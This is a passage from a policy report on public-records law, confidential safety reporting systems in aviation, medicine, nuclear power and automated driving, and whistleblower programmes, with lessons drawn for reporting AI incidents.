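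The institute said the public was entitled to examine research it had paid for. Many scientists saw the request as harassment, because Mann's published work was already open to criticism and his private emails mainly offered a chance to find embarrassing remarks. Both views could be right, since a request can have a legitimate purpose and still frighten the people whose emails it exposes.

In *American Tradition Institute v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled for the university without having to decide why the institute wanted the records. Virginia's law exempted research records "of a proprietary nature" from disclosure. The institute argued that this covered only records whose release would cause financial harm. The court held that the exemption also protected the university from other competitive disadvantages. It considered harm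 to research, staff recruitment, researchers' expectations of confidentiality and free thought.

News organisations had supported the institute because they were concerned that a broad exemption would let public universities hide too much. Protecting researchers this way does have that drawback, since the same exemption applies to a reporter investigating research fraud. Its advantage is that officials don't have to guess what kind of requester they are dealing with. But the university still went through three years of dispute, and a researcher elsewhere may have no such exemption.

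UK universities have had similar disputes over climate data and tobacco research, according to Cuillier and colleagues. In the best-known one, critics sent the University of East Anglia's climate unit dozens of requests within a few days in 2009.

### Do officials write less down?

Emails stolen from the East Anglia unit later that year included one in which its director, Phil Jones, asked a colleague to delete messages about an international climate report. An independent review called this an incitement to delete emails that others might request, though it found no evidence that anyone had deleted information after a request for it. The episode shows that fear of disclosure can put records at risk, but not how often this happens.

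The broader British evidence suggests that the effect is small. *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover, relied heavily on interviews with officials. It found little evidence that the act, which took effect in 2005, had made officials keep poorer records. Some decisions did go unrecorded, but officials also blamed leaks, email and a preference for informal meetings. Failing to keep a record of a decision could also be more dangerous for an official than having to release it.

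A parliamentary committee reviewed the act in 2012. Former ministers and senior civil servants told it that people had become less candid in writing, but the committee could not conclude that the act was responsible.

This evidence is limited because nobody can count notes that were never written, and officials may not admit to avoiding records. But it could also overstate the harm, since senior officials who dislike disclosure have a reason to exaggerate its effects. The studies justify some scepticism when a holder predicts that disclosure will end honest record-keeping.

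They are less reassuring about private companies. Civil servants work under record-keeping duties and may have to explain a decision to Parliament years later. An AI company can often shorten the time it keeps its logs, or tell staff to discuss a safety problem by phone, without breaking any general rule.

### Britain's rule against vexatious requests

UK law lets a public body refuse a vexatious request. The leading case concerned Alan Dransfield, who had asked Devon County Council for lightning-protection test results for a footbridge. The request was short and polite, but it followed a long and sometimes hostile correspondence. In 2013 the Upper Tribunal held that officials could consider that history. It set out four factors:

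- the burden on the public body and its staff
- the requester's motive
- the value or serious purpose of the request
- any harassment of staff, or distress to them

The tribunal did not intend these as a checklist or a formula. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the act, sums up the test as whether a request is a "disproportionate, manifestly unjustified, inappropriate or improper use" of the law.

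Public bodies seldom use the rule against vexatious requests. Cuillier and colleagues report that central government treats 3% of the requests it receives as vexatious, and local government 0.16%. Officials in their UK survey thought, on average, that 22% of requests were unduly burdensome. Much of the gap is probably healthy, since a large request can be reasonable. Some of it may exist because motive is hard to prove and officials find it daunting to accuse someone of being vexatious.

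Connecticut adopted a different version in 2017, borrowed from Ontario. An agency can ask the state's information commission to rule that someone is abusing the law, and the commission can bar that person from making requests for up to a year. The agency has to show a history of abuse, based on factors such as the number, scope and language of the requests. Motive and distress are not among the criteria. Agencies have filed a few dozen petitions, but commission staff have pursued only a few.

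### The case against judging motive

Advocates of open government object that rules like these leave the decision to officials, who have a motive to call a persistent critic a nuisance if that critic has embarrassed them. NFOIC, a US coalition of open-government groups, reports that state and local governments are already using labels such as "vexatious" and "unduly burdensome" to deny requests.

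Once the law allows officials to consider motive, they can easily treat a requester's politics as evidence against the request. In the federal survey, for example, one official who was asked about difficult requests named "nuisance requesters" affiliated with the Heritage Foundation "or other 'right leaning' organizations". Those requests may have been excessive, but their size alone would have shown that.

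Connecticut's approach answers much of this objection because an outside body decides after looking at the requester's conduct. It gives less protection against a first request sent purely to intimidate, because the requester has no history to examine. An exemption for the sensitive material would work better in that case.

### Fees, caps and identity checks

Higher fees are a simple way to discourage requests, and some federal respondents wanted them, including for the media. But a fee high enough to deter a company would exclude most individuals. Charging only commercial requesters more would be fairer, though agencies would have to classify requesters correctly. Kwoka found that the SEC had labelled SECProbes, a reseller, as news media. Excluding its requests, only 309 of the agency's roughly 12,000 requests came from the media.

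Volume caps don't depend on motive or wealth, but a requester can get around them by sending requests under several names, especially if software writes the requests. A cap therefore needs an identity check to work. UK law already requires a requester's name, and some British officials have used this requirement against suspected AI requests. Federal respondents suggested a test to prove that the requester is human. This might block a simple script, but it wouldn't stop a person from submitting AI-written text by hand. A strict identity check would also expose people who have good reason to fear the agency they are asking about.

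Cuillier and colleagues put caps, bans on AI and bans on anonymous requests among the less favourable options in their draft recommendations. They prefer better staffing and technology, early conversations with requesters, and separate queues that stop a huge request from delaying small ones. The federal subcommittee's one recommendation was that agencies regularly check whether their staff and technology match the workload. This addresses the part of the problem that agencies can control.

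### Publishing what people keep requesting

*FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016) argues that limiting commercial requests won't solve the problem, and that agencies should instead publish the records people routinely request. Everyone would then get them at the same time, so resellers would lose their advantage. Day & Day's vice president opposed the idea because "a good part of our business would go away."

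FOIA already requires agencies to post any released record that people have requested three or more times. Kwoka would have agencies also publish whole categories of records before anyone asks. The best example is the EPA, which estimated that 80% of its requests had been for environmental records about a particular property, often from consultants checking land before a sale. It built a website called MyProperty where anyone could search by address, and in 2016 added the certificates that buyers wanted.

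The SEC could do something similar with its investigations. Companies planning a deal often want to know whether the SEC has investigated the other party, and an answer of "no records" can be as useful to them as a document. A database could return that answer immediately, so staff would only need to review files that exist.

The proposal works less well when each record needs checking. The FDA issued 10,000 to 12,000 factory inspection forms a year, but people requested only about 25–35% of them. The agency released 93% of those in full, but staff had to read every one to find the few with confidential information. Publishing all the forms would have meant reviewing thousands that nobody had requested. AI incident reports would probably raise the same problem, since a mostly harmless report could still contain private messages or security details.

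The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* proposes that Congress require agencies to post their request logs at least quarterly, or twice a year if they receive few requests. The full committee approved this by 13 votes to none, with three abstentions. The logs would help agencies decide which records to publish next and make it easier to notice a campaign against one researcher or company. They would name most requesters, except people seeking their own files. This would discourage some harassment, but it could deter an employee who wants to check a safety complaint against their own company.

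## How company safety records are protected once government holds them

When someone files a FOIA request for a safety record that a company gave to a federal agency, the agency is the holder and the company is the subject. Companies have an advantage over the internet subscribers in the copyright cases because they usually learn of a request in time to object. Their main protection is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption much easier to use in 2019. Aviation and medicine have reporting systems that go further by promising confidentiality in return for candid accounts of mistakes.

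### Three meanings of "confidential"

Safety records seldom count as trade secrets. The D.C. Circuit limits that term to information closely tied to how a company makes its products, and in 2001 it held that information about airbags' features and performance did not qualify. Most disputes are therefore about whether a record contains confidential commercial information. FOIA does not define "confidential", and the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide for agencies, describes how the word's meaning has changed.

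| Decision | What an agency had to show before withholding |
|---|---|
| *National Parks* (D.C. Circuit, 1974) | Disclosure would make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position |
| *Critical Mass* (D.C. Circuit, 1992) | For voluntary submissions, only that the company would not customarily release the information; the 1974 test still applied to required ones |
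| *Argus Leader* (Supreme Court, 2019) | The company customarily and actually keeps the information private; a government promise of privacy may also be necessary |

The first case, *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Morton* (1974), concerned audits and financial statements of companies that ran concessions in national parks, according to ELR's legal digest. Its test made agencies predict the consequences of disclosure, which was difficult, but it stopped them from withholding a record merely because it would embarrass a company.

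*Critical Mass* concerned safety reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which electricity companies set up after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to inspect plants and share lessons. The reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, as ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes. INPO voluntarily gave some of them to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1984 an anti-nuclear project run by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the NRC for copies.

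The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts the eight years of litigation that followed. Trial judges ruled for the NRC twice, but both times an appeals panel found too little evidence that disclosure would damage the reports or the NRC's work. The full appeals court then voted seven to four to change the test, reasoning that the government's main concern with volunteered information is to keep receiving it. The four dissenters objected that the new rule ignored what the information was about.

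The NRC could have ordered companies to provide this kind of information. Because companies submitted it voluntarily, the commission could more easily withhold it from the public. The ruling therefore gave both regulators and companies a reason to prefer informal requests, even when a legal demand would have produced the same information.

*Argus Leader* removed most of the difference in protection between volunteered and required records. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received through the food stamp programme. Justice Gorsuch, writing for six justices, consulted 1960s dictionaries and found that "confidential" meant private or secret. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), he found no basis in the law's ordinary meaning for requiring that disclosure would cause substantial competitive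 harm.

Justice Breyer, in a partial dissent joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test was too strict but wanted agencies to show some genuine harm to a company's economic interests. He wrote that FOIA "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". His objection is especially strong for safety records, because companies decide how closely to guard their incident files. Gorsuch replied that promises of privacy may persuade companies to cooperate with the government.

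### What an agency may still have to release

FOIA's 2016 rule on foreseeable harm partly restored the harm requirement, but judges disagree about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. The federal appeals court in New York and several trial judges in Washington expect an agency to explain how disclosure would hurt the company's economic interests. A judge in California held that losing privacy is itself the harm, which leaves the requirement with almost no effect.

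The information must also be commercial, and not all safety records are. In 1998 a judge refused to treat records of medical emergencies on flights as commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that occurred on aircraft. In 2021 a New York judge was not persuaded that details of Volkswagen's compliance programme were commercial, although other courts had protected similar material. The D.C. Circuit treated the nuclear reports as commercial, partly because disclosure could affect the utilities' fortunes, but in 2023 it said that commercial consequences alone are not enough. An AI company would probably find it easier to protect a description of its model's design than an account of how the model injured somebody.

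Exemption 4 covers only information that came from outside the government. When the Veterans Administration tested hearing aids itself, a court held that the exemption did not cover the results. An agency that ran its own tests on an AI model might also have to release what it found, unless another exemption applied. It could still withhold findings that revealed what the company had supplied. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withheld its comments on Boeing's work to return the 737 MAX to service after two fatal crashes for this reason, and the courts upheld its decision.

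Agencies also have some control over whether a company can expect privacy. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a promise of confidentiality is essential to a claim of confidentiality, but several judges have ruled that an agency defeats such a claim if it announces in advance that it will publish the information. In one 2020 case, the Labor Department had said it would post the records online. A regulator designing an AI incident form could mark which answers it will publish. Companies would then know the terms before answering, and the regulator would have fewer disputes.

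### When a company sues to stop disclosure

A 1987 executive order gives companies a chance to object before an agency releases their records. If the agency thinks it may have to disclose confidential commercial information, it must normally notify the company and allow a reasonable time for objections. If the agency rejects the objections, it must explain why in writing and wait a reasonable number of days before disclosure, so that the company can go to court.

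The right to bring such a suit comes from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a U.S. Supreme Court case about equal opportunity records. As a government contractor, Chrysler had to report on the makeup of its workforce and its affirmative action programmes, and it sued when the government planned to release such records. The Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit an agency to withhold information but do not require it to, so a company can't use FOIA to block disclosure. The company can, however, ask a judge to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act.

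In these "reverse FOIA" suits, companies usually argue that disclosure would violate the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority. The act pushes officials toward withholding records, because releasing too much can be a crime, while wrongly withholding a record usually just leads to a lawsuit against the agency.

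In court, though, the company has the harder task. The Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA* explains that the company must justify secrecy, and that the judge normally considers only the file the agency compiled before the lawsuit. If the two sides' predictions about the effects of disclosure are equally plausible, the agency wins. Agencies lose when they ignore the company's evidence or give poor reasons. In 1999, the D.C. Circuit rejected each of NASA's reasons for releasing the detailed prices in a McDonnell Douglas contract. Most of these cases are older than *Argus Leader*, which widened the exemption in companies' favor.

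A company can also continue a case after the agency gives up. In *Argus Leader*, the Department of Agriculture lost in the trial court and did not appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, then joined the case and took it to the Supreme Court, as FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) describes. The newspaper argued that a victory for the grocers would only let the department choose again whether to disclose the data. The Court let the association continue because the government had said it would keep the data private unless a court ordered otherwise.

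Once an agency releases a record, the options for protecting it are much weaker. In 1993 an Oregon judge temporarily barred a requester from disclosing a chemical formula that an agency had released by mistake. But such an order works only if it comes before the requester shares the information.

### Aviation reports without names

Under Exemption 4, protection for someone who reports a mistake depends on later decisions by officials and judges. The Aviation Safety Reporting System avoids much of that uncertainty by removing the reporter's identity from the record.

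The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA began collecting confidential reports in 1975. Many pilots did not want to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection in 1976.

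Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can send NASA a report. Their names and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keep no copy. They also remove other identifying details, such as the airline's name, before adding the account to a public database. A FOIA request can't reveal the reporter's name because NASA no longer has it.

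The FAA offers two protections of its own. Its regulations forbid it from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation that it discovers in some other way, provided that the person:

- filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it
- broke the rule inadvertently
- was not involved in an accident or a crime, and did not show a lack of competence
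- has had no FAA violation in the previous five years

The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and put a violation on the person's record. NASA does not anonymise reports of accidents or crimes. It sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and crime reports to the Justice Department, and the FAA receives both. These exclusions prevent people from using a report to escape responsibility for a crash, but they also mean the most serious events need a separate investigation.

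AI companies would be harder to disguise than pilots. There are thousands of airline crews but only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, so a detailed account of a failure might identify the company even if it isn't named. Removing names from reports would work better for an individual engineer reporting a mistake than for a company reporting a failure in its own product.

### The patient safety privilege

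The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects an organisation's analysis of its mistakes without requiring anonymity. Congress passed it after the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. Hospitals were reluctant to write candidly about errors because an injured patient's lawyer could later demand the documents.

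Under the act, a hospital can collect information about errors and send it to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies reports from many hospitals. Most of these organisations are private, but they must meet federal conditions. The material becomes privileged "patient safety work product", which patients generally can't subpoena or use as evidence in court. If a federal agency receives it, FOIA requesters can't obtain it either. The privilege does not cover medical records, bills, or information that the hospital keeps separately from its patient safety system. These exclusions are meant to let patients obtain the facts of their own treatment while the hospital's later analysis stays protected.

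State courts had to decide whether the privilege covers a legally required report that a hospital puts into the protected system. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who died after elective spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital wanted a nurse's incident report. The nurse had written it within the hospital's patient safety system, and the hospital claimed the privilege. The Supreme Court of Kentucky ruled that the privilege did not cover information that state regulations required the hospital to record.

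The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of harmful medical incidents. A family sought such records after a woman suffered severe neurological injuries. The hospital produced some but claimed the privilege for others. The court held that the hospital could not withhold records that state law required it to keep merely because it had placed them in its patient safety system.

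Hospitals argued that such rulings would discourage the candour Congress wanted. That risk is real if a single form contains both the basic facts and a nurse's frank opinion of what went wrong. But if hospitals could protect any record by choosing where to store it, they could escape disclosure duties that legislatures had imposed. Kentucky's court later reached a reasonable compromise in a 2016 case about Baptist Health Richmond. It said that judges should examine records in the protected system only if the hospital had not met its state reporting duties outside it.

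Courts still differ on which documents are privileged. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Florida held that a document can be privileged even if a hospital also uses it for other purposes. An AI law that protected internal safety reviews would need to settle this question in its text, for example by requiring companies to keep a separate factual record of each incident.

### Crash reports with the story removed

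The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began collecting crash reports on automated driving in June 2021 without promising companies confidentiality. It ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, was active within 30 seconds of impact. Companies had one day after learning of the more serious crashes to report them. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold three answers as confidential business information: the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash.

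Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, let NHTSA publish most of its crash narratives. Tesla had nearly all of its narratives redacted, including those about its robotaxis in 2025. It defended this kind of secrecy in a FOIA lawsuit that *The Washington Post* brought against NHTSA, arguing that competitors could use the withheld details to assess its progress. A software version might well help a rival compare one release with the next, but a description of who turned in front of whom has less obvious competitive value. The agency could redact the technical details and publish the rest of the narrative.

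An amended order that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report a crash and dropped reports of some less serious crashes. For driver-assistance systems, a crash no longer counted solely because a vehicle was towed. For automated driving systems, companies could leave out minor crashes with property damage of $1,000 or less. These changes reduced paperwork but made later totals harder to compare with earlier ones.

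Even without narratives, the public data show the company and vehicle model, the month and place, the road and weather conditions, what the vehicle hit, and how badly anyone was hurt. In 2023 *The Washington Post* used NHTSA data to count 736 crashes and 17 deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology since 2019. The data couldn't show whether the technology had caused those crashes. They also couldn't show how often cars using it crashed per mile, because companies do not report miles driven. Tesla's cars send crash information to the company automatically, so it may learn of crashes that another manufacturer would miss. A company that monitors its products well can therefore look more dangerous than one that does not.

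Cruise, another driverless taxi company, shows how much a crash report's narrative matters. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A database entry that recorded only a pedestrian collision and a serious injury would also have omitted the dragging, which was the most important failure.

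### Does confidentiality bring in more reports?

The best-known evidence that confidentiality increases reporting comes from Denmark, which introduced a confidential reporting system for aviation in 2001. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the new system's first year. But the new law also protected reporters from punishment and made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. NASA's system in the United States has the same problem. It has received more than two million reports, but many pilots have another reason to file, because a report can save them from a suspension.

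Reporting to NASA is voluntary, so an increase in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that crews have become more willing to report. The reports are therefore more useful for discovering hazards than for measuring how common they are.

Confidentiality also doesn't help when people don't recognise that an event is worth reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harmful events that Medicare patients experienced. Staff often did not think the events were reportable. The patients had been in hospital in 2008, before the federal privilege was fully in operation, so the finding doesn't show how well the privilege works, but it does suggest that clear definitions and training matter as well as legal protection.

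The evidence on how confidentiality affects reporting is weaker for companies than for individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) said that *Argus Leader* might make some companies more willing to share information, but this was a prediction. A company that must report needs less encouragement than a pilot whose mistake nobody else noticed, though confidentiality may still affect how much detail the company includes.

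### Hazards the public does not hear about

The nuclear industry provides unusually direct evidence that confidentiality can keep safety warnings from the public. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent plants confidential warnings about safety problems, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its own. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC had decided not to issue about 12 notices over two years because INPO had already warned the plants. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so this was a small share of its warnings, but they concerned real hazards. One would have covered a type of relief valve that could leak and disable a safety system, a problem that had appeared at three plants over five years.

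NRC staff thought a second warning was unnecessary when INPO had already covered a subject. That makes sense if warnings are only for plant operators, but people who live near a plant have an interest in the same information. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices in those cases too.

The auditors found no evidence that the NRC was then substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, but in 1982 the agency had reduced one kind of special inspection partly because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC also told its inspectors to read INPO's evaluations at the plants but not to take them away, which left the agency without copies that anyone could request. Public Citizen, a long-standing critic of nuclear power, later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues raised in all eight areas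 that INPO evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Public Citizen could make this comparison only because it had seen the confidential reports.

The damage would have been greater without a separate duty to report. Nuclear plants had to tell the NRC about events such as reactor shutdowns, and those reports were public. INPO's confidentiality therefore hid its analysis and its warnings about wider problems, but much of the factual record of individual events remained available.

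AI developers have some good reasons to keep parts of their reports private. The 23 experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of security incidents involving AI agents, warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers could target the reporting system. But regulators also need to act on what they learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended collecting reports of harm partly so that existing regulators could address the risks those reports reveal. That would be difficult if the regulators had promised not to use the reports for enforcement.

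Near misses are a more promising subject for a confidential system. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted systems for monitoring near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have them. The EU's reporting duty mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a confidential system would collect information that the public does not currently get.

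## Whistleblower channels and their filters

A confidential reporting system still lets the company decide what to report. A whistleblower can send a regulator a record the company left out. Nobody has to demand the record, because the whistleblower already knows it exists, decides that it matters and chooses who should see it. The law's role is to stop the employer from punishing or silencing the whistleblower.

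Whistleblower channels avoid a weakness of subpoenas and FOIA requests, which have to describe records that the requester has usually never seen. An engineer who watched a safety test fail can name the test and the file. But insiders can be mistaken, hold a grudge or know only part of the story, and no clerk or judge reviews a tip before it is sent. Filtering happens afterwards, when an agency chooses which tips to pursue and the law determines who gets money or protection.

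### A tip to the SEC

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Anyone can send the SEC a tip about a possible violation of securities law. People who want an award must declare, under penalty of perjury, that their information is true as far as they know. They can stay anonymous and still qualify if a lawyer represents them.

SEC staff decide whether to investigate each tip. If a tip leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can claim 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the information must be original and provided voluntarily, so someone who waits for investigators to ask gets nothing. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had unreasonably delayed reporting, and four because the whistleblower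 had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. It can increase awards for people who also used their company's internal reporting system.

The SEC must keep secret any information that could identify a whistleblower, with a few exceptions, such as evidence that it has to give a defendant. An employer can still guess who the whistleblower is, especially if only three people saw the document that the SEC received.

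An SEC rule also forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation. A company can break the rule through the wording of a confidentiality agreement, even if it never tries to enforce the agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. The rule therefore applies to private companies, which until now have included most leading AI developers.

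### Twelve thousand tips from two people

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them, or 44%. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before.

The SEC can permanently bar people from the programme if they file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. This power does not cover frivolous tips, so the SEC cannot use it against someone who sends thousands of them but never claims an award.

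The programme can survive this because the SEC doesn't have to answer every tipster. A FOIA office that received 12,000 requests from two people would have to process every one by a legal deadline. The SEC can put a prolific sender's tips aside, although a good tip may then wait behind thousands of useless ones.

SEC whistleblower awards fell from $255 million in 2024 to $60 million, shared among 48 people, in 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). The SEC then refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August total payments were slightly ahead of the previous year's, but Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that the average award had never been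 smaller. One very large case can distort a year's total, so the SEC has not necessarily become less generous. The figures could still discourage someone deciding whether to risk a career for an uncertain reward.

### Whom to tell, and what to prove

Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates and recover twice their lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this right to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty, had told senior managers about suspected violations but had not contacted the SEC before the company fired him. The Court ruled against him unanimously, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

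An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, does protect employees of listed companies who report only to their managers. But they must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and Somers had not. *Digital Realty* gives cautious employees a good reason to contact the SEC before telling their managers, which is bad for companies that would rather hear about a problem first and fix it.

The Supreme Court made it easier for whistleblowers to win retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the bank's clients, told his supervisor that colleagues on a trading desk had pressed him to make it more favourable. UBS fired him soon afterwards. The bank argued that he had to prove it meant to retaliate, but the Court unanimously disagreed. An employee has to show only that the whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal.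 The employer can then win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

This matters because the employer has most of the evidence about its own motives. Even after Murray's victory, an appeals court threw out the jury verdict awarding him nearly $1 million because of a different mistake in the judge's instructions to the jury. That ruling came in 2025, 13 years after he lost his job.

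### Suing for the government

The False Claims Act goes further and lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* lawsuit and the person who brings it a relator. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, sets out the procedure:

1. The relator files a complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, so the accused company doesn't learn of it.
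2. The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate, and a judge can extend this for good cause.
3. If the department joins the lawsuit, it takes charge. If it declines, the relator can continue without it.
4. The department can still step in later and ask the judge to end the case, even if the relator objects.

A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and the relator usually receives 15% to 30% of the recovery. The seal gives the government time to gather evidence quietly. It also temporarily protects the company from the reputational harm of a public accusation.

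Another filter, the public disclosure bar, blocks most lawsuits that repeat allegations already made in the news media, a federal report or certain official hearings. A relator who is an original source of the information can still sue, and the government can ask the judge not to apply the bar. In *Schindler Elevator v. Kirk* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an agency's written answer to a FOIA request counts as a federal report. Someone who uses FOIA to uncover a fraud may therefore be unable to sue over it, while an insider who witnessed the same fraud often can.

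Relators filed a record 1,297 lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Lawsuits that relators filed that year or earlier produced $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. By April 2026, relators had already filed more than 780 lawsuits in fiscal year 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

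The Department of Justice's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* attributes the increase largely to people and companies who search public government data for signs of fraud, rather than to whistleblowers in the usual sense. These data miners now file almost as many complaints as insiders do, according to *DOJ Launches FOCUS Initiative, Seeks Data Miners* (Crawford, 2026). The department plans to favour those who can explain why their signals reliably point to fraud. This is a sensible way to ration attention, because software can produce accusations much faster than lawyers can investigate them.

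### When the government ends the case

The Justice Department has also become more willing to dismiss relators' lawsuits. Senator Grassley (2026), who wrote the 1986 amendments that strengthened the act, asked the department about reports that it had dismissed 25 cases over relators' objections in 2025, compared with about six a year under the previous administration. He worries that an agency may oppose a lawsuit because it is embarrassed to have missed the fraud, and that people will not risk their careers on a case the government can dismiss years later.

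The department needs some power to dismiss these lawsuits, since they are brought in its name and can force agencies to spend time producing evidence. The 25 dismissals are also few compared with the number of new filings. It is harder to tell whether the department dismisses only weak cases.

Brook Jackson's case shows why that can be difficult to judge. In September 2020 she began work at Ventavia, which ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Within about two weeks she had repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, recommended pausing enrolment and contacted the FDA. Ventavia fired her on the day she contacted the FDA, saying she was not a "good fit".

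Jackson sued for fraud. The government at first declined to join, then asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. In November 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas upheld the dismissal. Her retaliation claim also failed, because the trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that she did anything the False Claims Act protects, or that Ventavia knew she had. The act protects efforts to stop fraud against the government, and a warning that a company is running a medical trial badly may not qualify.

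### *Zafirov* and the constitution

A constitutional challenge could end these lawsuits. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and other companies of making Medicare patients look sicker than they were to collect more money. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Mizelle in Florida dismissed her case. She reasoned that a relator uses the power of the United States and so must be properly appointed, like other federal officers.

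The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed Mizelle on September 1, 2026. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* explains that the court found that a relator does not hold a continuing government position, because the role is personal, lasts for one case and carries no regular pay. The court sent two other arguments back to Mizelle: that the lawsuits give away the president's power, and that they interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

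The defendants had until October 16 to ask for a rehearing and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). By early December there seemed to be no public report that they had done either. Every appeals court to consider the question has upheld the lawsuits, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). But challenges are pending in the Third Circuit and again in the Fifth, where two judges have recently questioned that court's 2001 decision upholding the lawsuits. Three Supreme Court justices expressed doubts in 2023, though the Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026.

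Anyone designing a similar programme for AI should take this risk seriously. The SEC's model avoids it because the whistleblower only supplies information and the agency decides whether to bring a case.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke the rule against impeding reports.

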